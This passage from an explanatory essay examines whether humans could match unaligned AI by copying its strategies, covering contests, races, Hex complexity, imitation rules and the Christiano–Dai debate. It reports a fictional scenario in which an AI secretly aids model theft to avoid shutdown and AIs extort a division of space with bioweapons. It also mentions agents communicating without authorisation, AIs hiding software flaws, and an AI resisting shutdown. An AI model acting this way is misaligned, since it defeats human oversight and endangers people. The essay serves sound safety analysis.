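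But the follower also learns from the leader. In Gan's model, knowledge that spreads from the leader closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month, and at the start it supplies 81% of the follower's progress. This makes a lead harder to extend. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because there is less to learn as the gap closes. If the leader slows to below the pace of the follower's own research, the follower eventually overtakes it unless the leader reaches the end first.

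Gan chose the numbers to match a published scenario, so they don't show whether real leads compound. Some evidence suggests that real leads haven't always done so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues against expecting a durable American lead and cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. However, people still did most AI research in those years, and the dominance doctrine is about what happens once they no longer do.

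### Saving and spending

A group can also fall behind because it spends more. In Christiano's example, an AI starts with 1 unit and people start with 99. If the AI saves its whole unit and people save only 9.9 of theirs, the AI owns about 9% of all savings.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. He separates people's preferences about the long-term future from their other preferences and gives each set its own budget. If people set aside 9.9 units once and reinvest all the earnings, those units grow as fast as the AI's, and the AI's share stays at 9%.

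People lose more if they treat the 99 units as a single fund and keep spending nine tenths of what it earns. At a return of 10% a year, the AI's resources grow by 10% a year and people's by only 1%. The AI would have about 42% of the total after 50 years and more than half after 54. So whether the loss happens once or keeps growing depends on whether people avoid spending their long-term savings on their other wishes.

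Pooling can undo the one-time loss if *r* is above 1. With *r* at 2, one human block of 9.9 units has a weight of 98 against the AI's 1, and the AI's share falls back to about 1%. With *r* at 0.5, the AI gets 24% against the same block.

### Threats and gambles

So far the competitors have divided a fixed total. Christiano also considers a world in which 1% of the agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The other 99% can't copy this strategy to the same effect, because they would be risking 99% of the resources to gain 1%.

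If people give in, they keep 50%. If they refuse, they keep 99% unless the minority carries out its threat. Counting only their average share, they do better by giving in if they think there is more than a 49.5% chance that the threat is real. If the minority asks for only 10%, that threshold falls to about 9%.

Another group with 1% could make the same threat, but the hundred groups can't all get half. Most of them would also have more to lose than an AI that only wants paperclips. If the world ended, the AI would lose only its own 1%, while people would also lose everything other people might have done with the future.

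A majority that always gives in to threats also encourages other groups to make them, so it may have good reason to refuse a demand that looks easy to meet. It could also try to prevent the threat from arising. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk points out that this might be very hard if a small group could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread and destroy whatever it reached. People would need to police every place where someone might attempt it.

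A group can also put everyone at risk without making a threat. Christiano's example is agents that don't care whether the world is destroyed and can therefore use productive but dangerous methods. A small group doesn't even have to be that indifferent. Imagine a technology that doubles its user's resources but has a 5% chance of destroying everything:

- An AI with 1 of the world's 100 units would go up to 2 of 101 units if it survived, almost 2%. Allowing for the risk, it averages about 1.9%, so the gamble pays.
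- People with the other 99 units, acting together, would go up only from 99% to 99.5%. Allowing for the risk, they average about 94.5%, so the gamble doesn't pay.

The AI takes the whole gain but bears only a hundredth of the loss. If people copied it by forming 99 groups that each took a separate gamble, the AI and each group would keep exactly 1% of whatever was left. But the chance that the world would survive all 100 gambles is only 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%.

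Christiano doesn't expect recklessness to matter much, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Fewer people want to kill everyone than are careless, but he doesn't think the difference is large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He adds that this depends on the technology and could change.

### Races that nobody wants

Carlsmith thinks people too often confuse threats, which help whoever makes them, with conflicts that leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, for example, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and could agree to limit them. He is fairly optimistic about avoiding such losses because nobody wants them, and he hopes better technology will make agreements easier to keep. Agreements can't prevent losses in the same way when a rival gains from the conflict or, like his locusts, enjoys it.

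Tullock's game has waste of the first kind. If ten equal players compete for a prize worth 100 and *r* is 1, each does best by bidding 9 when the others do the same. Each wins 10 on average, so the competition uses up 90% of the prize. If they all halved their bids, their chances would stay the same, by the third axiom, and each would gain 5.5 on average instead of 1. But each would then be tempted to bid more than the others, so they would need a way to enforce an agreement to bid less.

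AI companies face a similar problem, with the added risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each develop a technology until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm earns more when its own technology is more advanced and less when its rival's is. While either firm continues, a disaster could end all profits for both, and this risk may rise as the technology advances.

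If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends. Beyond a certain point, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, because the extra profit is no longer worth the risk. Each firm can therefore stop at that point, knowing the other will follow.

If the firms learn of each other's decisions only after a long delay, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stops first falls behind its rival, and the disaster may still happen before the rival finds out and stops too.

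Doubt about the rival can do the same damage. Suppose there is some chance that the rival is what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy type", which never stops. They study a case in which each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did:

- With low trust, the firms race until the disaster in every equilibrium.
- With intermediate trust, the firms might stop immediately or race until the disaster.
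- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

So even if both firms are sensible, the suspicion that one of them is reckless can be enough to cause a disaster. Christiano instead considers what reckless agents might do themselves.

Better information doesn't always help. At intermediate levels of trust, learning sooner that the rival has stopped can make each firm prefer to wait for the other to stop first, so neither stops immediately. If they learn even sooner, stopping immediately works again.

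Monotonicity can fail in these races. An extra advance raises a firm's profits, but it also raises the shared risk, which can leave the firm worse off overall. Gan finds a similar effect when two countries agree to pause AI development. Their stock of computers keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly broke the agreement could advance faster. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six after two years.

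When the countries have less time to respond, each has to watch the other more closely, which costs more. With the costs Gan assumes, the agreement can last almost 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. An agreement is harder to keep between evenly matched countries. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

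Each country is still better off with more computers if the other's number stays the same. But when both have more, they have less time to save the agreement.

### Attack and defence in space

When a group can't bargain with its rivals, whether it keeps its share depends a lot on how easily it can defend what it has. Some versions of Tullock's formula account for this by multiplying one side's weight. Suppose *r* is 1 and an AI uses 10 units to attack territory that people defend with 90. If each unit counts three times as much in defence as in attack, the AI wins only about 3.6% of the territory. If each unit counts three times as much in attack instead, the AI wins 25%.

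Carlsmith has heard it argued that defence is easier in space because everyone's spacecraft eventually reach the same top speed, so burning more resources stops being useful. He says he isn't an expert on the physics. The commenter who thought defence was about 80% likely to be easier also thought that people should prepare serious countermeasures while the question is open.

Even strong defences would protect only territory that someone already holds. The same commenter expects there might be a race to launch space probes, which would disadvantage people who want to think before launching. They might keep everything they had claimed while others claimed most of the universe. An advantage for defenders also wouldn't help against an attack like vacuum decay, which doesn't need to capture anything.

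### A scenario that ends in a deal

The AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) combines leads, pooling and threats. In 2027, the scenario's leading American company is only a month ahead of two American competitors, and a Chinese company is six months behind.

These leads don't last. Chinese hackers steal the leading company's models twice, and the second time the company's most capable AI, Agent-4, secretly helps them because it expects to be shut down. Agent-4 and the Chinese company's AI, later called Deep-2, are both unaligned, and they join forces. The two trailing American companies merge, and the US government sells them most of the leader's computing power. This lets their mostly aligned AI, Elara-3, overtake the others. Pooled resources therefore matter more in this story than a month's lead, as they would in a contest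 with *r* above 1.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain influence over weapons in several countries and prepare biological weapons. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves. So they offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 agrees, and Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and the United States and its allies 25%.

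The weaker side gets three quarters, far more than its chance of winning. Someone who cared only about the average share would have refused, since a 90% chance of keeping everything is worth much more than a certain quarter. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts because a war would kill people it wants to protect, and because, like the people it represents, it would rather be sure of a small part of the universe than risk losing everything. The unaligned AIs care much less about that risk. Both reasons depend on what each side values, so people couldn't have made the same threat as successfully.

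The deal also needs enforcement, because each side would break it if it could win outright. The countries first shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The three AIs then design a new AI, Consensus-1, to police the public treaty between the countries and the secret division of space. Most governments don't know about the second task.

The scenario shows how such a deal might come about, but it isn't evidence that one is likely. Its author chose the version in which the agreement holds partly because it was easier to work out. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. He still took the story seriously because similar things happen quite often when his group has people act out such crises.

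## Finding, observing and copying a strategy

To match a rival, a competitor with the same moves and enough resources still has to find a good plan, either by searching for one or by watching the rival. Strategy-stealing proofs help with neither. The proof for Hex shows that the first player can win on every board with equal sides, but people have found winning strategies only for small boards.

### Which Hex boards are solved

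*A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) calls the standard 11×11 board "ultra-weakly solved", meaning that we know who wins with perfect play but not how to win. A game is weakly solved if we also know a winning strategy from the starting position, and strongly solved if we know how to play perfectly from every position.

According to *HEX and Neurodynamic Programming* (2020), Yang solved several openings on the 7×7 board by hand in 2001, dividing the board into small local games and finding a strategy for each. Two years later, Ryan Hayward's group at the University of Alberta solved all 49 openings by computer. The group's solver later solved the 8×8 board, and a university news page reports that it finished the last 9×9 openings in April 2012. In March 2013 the solver showed that opening in the centre wins on the 10×10 board.

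The 10×10 board seems to be the largest Hex board solved so far. *Expected Work Search* (2024), a paper on a general method for solving games, still describes it as the state of the art. Researchers know four winning openings on 10×10, but they don't yet know the result of every opening, as they do for 9×9.

These solvers avoid trying every move by filling in parts of the board without playing them out, using methods that Henderson and Hayward describe. A cell is dead if its colour can't affect who wins, however the players fill the rest of the board, so the solver can give it any colour. A group of cells is captured by Red if Red can answer every blue move there so that each cell in the group ends up red or dead. The solver can then colour the whole group red.

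This kind of knowledge greatly shortens the search. In one test, *Expected Work Search* examined more than 93 million positions to solve the 6×6 board without knowledge of Hex. With some basic knowledge, it examined only 26 positions, and it solved the 8×8 board in less than four minutes. But nobody has found a rule that gives a winning opening on every board, or a method whose running time stays manageable as the board grows. Henderson and Hayward wrote in 2015 that this problem had been open for about 60 years.

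### How hard it is to find the move

The proofs give no winning move, and Bodwin and Grossman show that this is due to more than a lack of clever analysis, at least for the general kinds of game to which the proofs apply.

In an extreme case, we start with any game without draws and let the first player choose which side to play. The strategy-stealing argument proves in one line that the first player can win, since if one choice loses, the other must win. But to make the right choice, the first player has to know who wins the original game, which may be arbitrarily complicated.

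Bodwin and Grossman use the class PSPACE to measure how hard such problems are. It contains every problem that a computer can solve, with no limit on time, in an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The problem of solving a game is often in PSPACE because a program that tries every line of play only has to remember the line it is currently examining. On an *n*×*n* Hex board, a line has at most *n*² moves, although the number of lines is enormous.

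A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Finding a winning opening is PSPACE-hard in poset games with a least element, the family that includes Chomp. The proof starts from Daniel Grier's 2013 result that deciding who wins an arbitrary poset game is PSPACE-hard. Such a game may have no least element, so either player might win.

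Take any poset *P* and add a new element *m* below all the others. The first player can now win, by the argument used for Chomp. Suppose we had a fast method that always named a winning opening in the enlarged game:

- If the second player wins *P*, then *m* is a winning opening, because removing it leaves the opponent to move first in *P*. It is also the only one. Any other opening removes *m* and at least one more element, which leaves a position that the first player could have reached in one move in *P*. Every such position is lost for the player who leaves it.
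- If the first player wins *P*, then *m* is a losing opening, because removing it lets the opponent move first in *P*. The method must name something else.

We could therefore find out who wins *P* by adding *m* and checking whether the method names it.

For example, let *P* consist of two elements *a* and *b*, with neither below the other. The second player wins *P* by taking whichever element the first player leaves. After we add *m*, the first player wins by taking *m*, because the opponent then has to take *a* or *b*, and the first player takes the other. Opening with *a* also removes *m*, and the opponent wins by taking *b*. If *P* contains only *a*, the first player wins it, and the winning opening in the enlarged game is *a* instead of *m*.

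### Two copies of a Hex board

The result for symmetric Maker-Maker games, the family that includes Hex, is harder to prove. The proof starts from a half-filled Hex board with Red to move. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from such a position is PSPACE-hard. The position usually isn't symmetric, so strategy stealing doesn't apply to it directly.

Bodwin and Grossman build a new game from two copies of the position and two extra elements, *r* and *b*. Both players have the same winning sets:

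- *r* together with cells that complete a red chain on either copy
- *b* together with cells that complete a blue chain on both copies
- *r* and *b* together

Taking *r* amounts to choosing Red, and taking *b* amounts to choosing Blue. The new game can't end in a draw, because each copy has exactly one winner when it is full. It follows by strategy stealing that the first player can win.

Suppose the first player opens with *b*. The second player has to take *r*, or else the first player would take it next and win with both. The first player then moves again.

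If Blue can win the original position, the first player makes any move and then answers each of the opponent's moves on the same copy, following Blue's winning strategy. This produces a blue chain on both copies. If Red can win the original position, the first player loses, because after the first player moves on one copy, the second player goes first on the other and wins there as Red, whatever happens on the first copy.

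So *b* is a winning opening exactly when Blue can win the original position. Bodwin and Grossman also check that no other opening wins when Blue can win. We could therefore use a fast method for finding a winning opening to determine who wins any half-filled Hex board.

The second copy stops the extra turn from spoiling the result. With only one copy, the first player could take *b*, move first as Blue, and possibly win a position that Red would have won with the first move.

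Neither result shows that finding a winning opening is hard in Hex or Chomp. The proofs require enough different games to encode every problem in PSPACE, but there is only one empty Hex board of each size. Showing that the empty boards are PSPACE-hard would settle a famous open question about whether certain classes of problems differ. A fast rule for Hex may therefore exist. Bodwin and Grossman also leave open whether each Hex board has a reasonably small program that plays it perfectly, even if finding that program is hard.

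### Players with limited computing power

A player who can win in theory may lose in practice because the winning move takes too long to find. Bodwin and Grossman illustrate this with a game that works like a lock:

1. The first player publishes a small program that accepts some inputs and rejects all others.
2. The second player wins by naming an input that the program accepts.
3. If the second player can't, the first player wins by naming one. If the first player can't either, the second player wins.

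With unlimited computing power, the second player always wins by naming an accepted input if one exists and waiting otherwise. But if both players have only a realistic amount of time, the first player can pick a secret number, put it through a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and publish a program that accepts any input giving the same result. The first player knows one such input, and the second player probably can't find any. So the first player probably wins, if the usual assumptions of cryptography are correct.

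In symmetric Maker-Maker games without draws, going first remains an advantage for players with limited computing power, because an extra move never hurts. In Hex, Red can take any program that plays well as Blue and use it with a circled stone, as in Nash's proof. This takes hardly more computing than the original program.

Bodwin and Grossman say the same isn't clearly true of poset games, because a bad first move can turn a winning position into a losing one, as in Chomp.

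If the first player has a copy of the opponent's program, though, and the program always makes the same move in the same position, the argument for Chomp gives a practical method. The first player bites the corner on a private bar and lets the program play both sides to the end. If the side that bit the corner wins, the first player makes that side's moves in the real game, starting with the corner. If the other side wins, the first player opens with that side's first bite, which leaves the same bar, and then makes that side's remaining moves. Either way, the opponent's program repeats the losing side's moves from the private game.

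This requires knowing only how this particular opponent plays, not the perfect way to play Chomp. But most competitors don't have a copy of their opponent's program. They can usually see only what the opponent has done and how well it worked.

### Copying whoever did better

The economists Peter Duersch, Jörg Oechssler and Burkhard Schipper studied a player, the imitator, who uses only this information in a repeated symmetric two-player game. After each round, the imitator copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned more, and otherwise repeats their own.

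The idea came from an experiment in which people played a simple market game against computer programs. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that copied the more successful player. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) asked how badly this copying rule could lose to the toughest possible opponent, one who knows what the imitator will do, never makes a mistake, has unlimited patience, and wants only to finish as far ahead as possible.

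The game of chicken shows why even this opponent may gain little. Two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve. If both swerve, each gets 3. If one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0.

Suppose the imitator starts by swerving. The opponent can drive straight and finish the round 3 points ahead, but the imitator drives straight from then on. The opponent can then either drive straight too, so that both get 0, or swerve and score less than the imitator. So the opponent never gets more than 3 points ahead, however long they play.

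In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, an opponent can beat the imitator in every round. If the imitator starts with rock, the opponent plays paper, then scissors, then rock, and so on. Economists call this a money pump because the opponent can take money from the imitator indefinitely.

Duersch and colleagues prove that in finite symmetric two-player games, an opponent can do this only if the game contains a cycle of the same kind, meaning a set of actions in which every action loses to another action in the set. The imitator changes action only after losing, and it switches to the action that beat it. It therefore either stops switching at some point, after which the opponent can't gain any more, or returns to an earlier action, which completes a cycle.

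Duersch and colleagues call imitation "essentially unbeatable" in games where the imitator's total loss never exceeds the most a player can lose in a single round. These include every symmetric game with only two actions, such as chicken, and every game where each action has a fixed score and the difference between the players' scores determines how far ahead one of them finishes.

Suppose actions A, B and C have scores of 0, 3 and 5, and the imitator starts with A. An opponent who plays C gains 5 points immediately. An opponent who plays B first gains 3, then gains 2 more by playing C against the imitator's B. The total is 5 either way, and the opponent can gain nothing more once the imitator plays C.

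One of their examples is an arms race between two countries, but they assume that the benefit is proportional to the difference in arms, which excludes races in which a small lead brings victory. They also show that a two-player Tullock contest with *r* = 1 has no money pump if the players choose from a finite list of bids, though they don't prove that the total loss is limited to what can be lost in one round.

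An imitator can be hard to beat and still do badly. In chicken, the imitator ends up level with an opponent who drives straight, but both get 0 in every later round when they could have had 3. Duersch and colleagues note that an opponent who wants a high total rather than just a lead would swerve every time. People who copied one of Carlsmith's locusts would be in the same position as the imitator.

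### How a rival can mislead a copier

An imitator's results depend on whom it copies and when. Tit-for-tat, the best-known copying rule, repeats the opponent's last action whether or not it worked. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) prove in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* that this rule is essentially unbeatable only in games with fixed scores like those above, which are called exact potential games.

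They give an example with three actions. A beats B by 1 point, C beats A by 1, and C beats B by 10. Nothing beats C, so a player who copies only successful actions stays with C once they get there. But the opponent can lead a tit-for-tat player in a circle:

| Opponent plays | Tit-for-tat player copies the last round and plays | Opponent's lead in the round |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | −1 |
| C | B | +10 |
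| A | C | −1 |

The opponent gains 8 points every three rounds by deliberately losing two of them.

How an imitator responds to ties can also matter. Suppose two firms sell the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. The imitator starts by charging exactly what the product costs to make, so neither firm can make a profit. If the imitator also copies the opponent when their profits are equal, the opponent can raise its price, wait for the imitator to follow, and then undercut the imitator a little at a time until the price is back at cost, and then repeat the cycle. An imitator that repeats its own action after a tie never raises its price.

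With three players, even copying only successful actions can fail. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) extends the rule by having the imitator copy whichever other player did best, choosing at random if several tied. In an example from *Unbeatable Imitation*, three firms choose how much to produce. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total output. Two of the firms work together against the third:

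1. The partners make 22.5 units each and the imitator makes none. The price is 55, and the partners earn 1,012.50 each.
2. The imitator copies them and makes 22.5. One partner now makes nothing and the other makes 68, which pushes the price down to 9.50. The imitator loses 11.25, the partner who flooded the market loses 34, and the partner who made nothing loses nothing.
3. The idle partner did best, so the imitator copies that partner and makes nothing. The partners go back to 22.5 units each.

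The partners take turns flooding the market, so they share the cost. Together they earn 2,025 in one round and lose 34 in the next, while the imitator never makes a profit. A group can therefore control a copier by letting one of its members look successful. Duersch and colleagues point out that these opponents are extremely sophisticated, and that less capable ones might not manage it.

### Seeing a rival's plan

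All these rules require the copier to see what the rival did and how well it worked. Taylor's theorem about majorities requires knowing the rival's policy itself, which may be harder to learn.

A plan that thousands of people have to carry out is hard to keep secret, but a few AI systems may be able to hide theirs. This fits Taylor's suspicion that small groups are better placed to spy. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had communicated with one another in unauthorised ways.

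Even people who can see what a rival does may not know what to copy, because their circumstances are different. Suppose an AI gains influence by buying the land next to its own data centre. People can't buy the same land, and land next to someone else's data centre would be less useful to them. They would have to copy the rule behind the purchase, such as "buy the land next to whatever you already own", but many rules fit a single purchase.

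Copying also takes time, and in some games being one move late is enough to lose. Suppose O answers each of X's moves in tic-tac-toe by taking the opposite cell. X takes the top left, O the bottom right, X the top middle and O the bottom middle. X then takes the top right and wins, while O is one cell short of completing the bottom row. O should have blocked at the top right instead of copying X's second move.

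A reader of Christiano's post made the same point with two cowboys in a duel. Shooting first is a good strategy, but a cowboy who learns it by being shot learns it too late to use it. Likewise, the guarantee that an imitator loses at most one round's difference doesn't help if one round can end the game.

When a delay in copying a strategy isn't fatal, the share of resources lost depends on how fast the rival grows in the meantime. Suppose an AI with 1 of the world's 100 units finds a method that doubles its resources every six months. People start using the method three months later with their 99 units, which haven't grown. The AI then has about 1.4% of the total, and its share stays there because both sides now grow equally fast. If the method doubles resources every month, the same delay leaves the AI with about 7.5%.

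Saxe puts the lag of open AI models behind closed ones at a few months, which gives a rough idea of how long copying takes. But the lag doesn't measure copying alone, because open-model developers also do their own research, and companies can use a new model internally before anyone outside sees it. An unaligned AI that hid its methods would presumably be harder to copy than companies that sell theirs.

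### Running the same search

These problems are less serious if, as Christiano imagines, the aligned AI searches for plans the same way as the unaligned one, because people then don't have to watch their rival. Hard problems also needn't favour the unaligned AI. If the best plan is too hard for any computer to find, both sides have to use whatever a similar search finds. But the first player in the lock game has an advantage without being better at searching, because it chose the answer before setting the problem. Similarly, an unaligned AI could hide a flaw in software it writes, and an equally capable AI might fail to find it.

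Searching also protects people from a rival who wants to be copied. Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI could look for a claim that people's AI can't check with its owner and that, if true, would make the unaligned AI likely to win a future war. It would then start to treat the claim as probable. If people's AI copied this belief, it would expect to lose the war and might accept a terrible deal to avoid it. Christiano wasn't sure he had understood the example, but replied that he didn't imagine the aligned AI literally observing and copying its rival.

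Dai also suggested that an unaligned AI might deliberately use methods that involve great suffering, so that people wouldn't want to copy it. Christiano said it wasn't clear to him whether this was possible.

### Plans that people can't judge

Dai's main objection was that the two AIs can't really run the same search. An unaligned AI looks for the best way to reach its own long-term goal. The kind of AI Christiano hoped to build has no such goal. It serves what its user wants in the near future and is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down.

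Christiano replied that the strategy-stealing assumption is about turning one kind of plan into the other. The aligned AI would look for a plan that is useful for many long-term goals. Even if it understood nothing else about its user, it should do no worse than that plan.

Dai then asked what happens if the user doesn't realise that something is valuable, such as a strategic location, a reputation, or a technology that takes a long time to develop. If people decide which of these to pursue, he didn't see how they could compete with an AI that plans far better than any human.

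Christiano thought it would be enough for the user and the AI to understand the argument. If the user expects a rival's resources to be more useful than their own, the AI can see that the user would be better off if the AI copied the rival.

Dai answered with the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI. A player may know that the AI is getting the better position and still be unable to do anything about it. The only remedy is to let another AI that aims directly at winning choose every move.

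The example is strong, but chess has rules that define winning, so a player can hand over the moves without worrying about what the AI will do with them. Nobody has an equally exact definition of what people want from the future, so if they hand over every decision, they depend on the AI having understood them correctly.

Much of the later discussion was about how broad a user's short-term wishes can be. Christiano said he meant something more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than instructions like starting a car company. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had used much narrower examples, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug. He suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow wishes to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete.

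Christiano replied that the narrow examples described steps in training, in which the AI isn't meant to become more capable than its overseer. The AI that people eventually used would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of what resources are worth would take into account everything an unaligned AI knows. He also said that by preferences he meant what people would want after reflection, not what they would say if asked now.

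Other readers found this confusing, and one of them distinguished understanding a plan from evaluating it. People understand a plan if they grasp the reasons for it themselves, perhaps after an AI has explained them. They can evaluate a plan without understanding it if they have a reliable procedure, possibly involving other AI systems, for judging how good it is. An AI limited to plans that people understand can't match a rival whose plans people can't understand, so the reader guessed that Christiano meant plans that people can evaluate.

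This answers part of Dai's objection, since a plan doesn't have to be simple enough for a person to follow. But it moves the difficulty to the procedure, because people who can't understand a plan can't easily tell whether the systems that recommend it have made a mistake.

An AI that acts on what people would want after reflection may also be harder to control. Dai pointed out that if such an AI concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, it might resist being switched off. Christiano answered that serving someone's considered wishes and being corrigible are different, and that people might want to require an AI to accept correction in every case, as a precaution. That would protect them from an AI that had misjudged their wishes, but it would also let them mistakenly stop a good plan, and an unaligned rival would have no such limit.

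Dai added that the AI would have to learn how its user would want to reflect and whose reflection to predict. He didn't think either was obviously easy. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, even though nobody has a clear definition of what that is. He thought this was the main way the approach was likely to fail.
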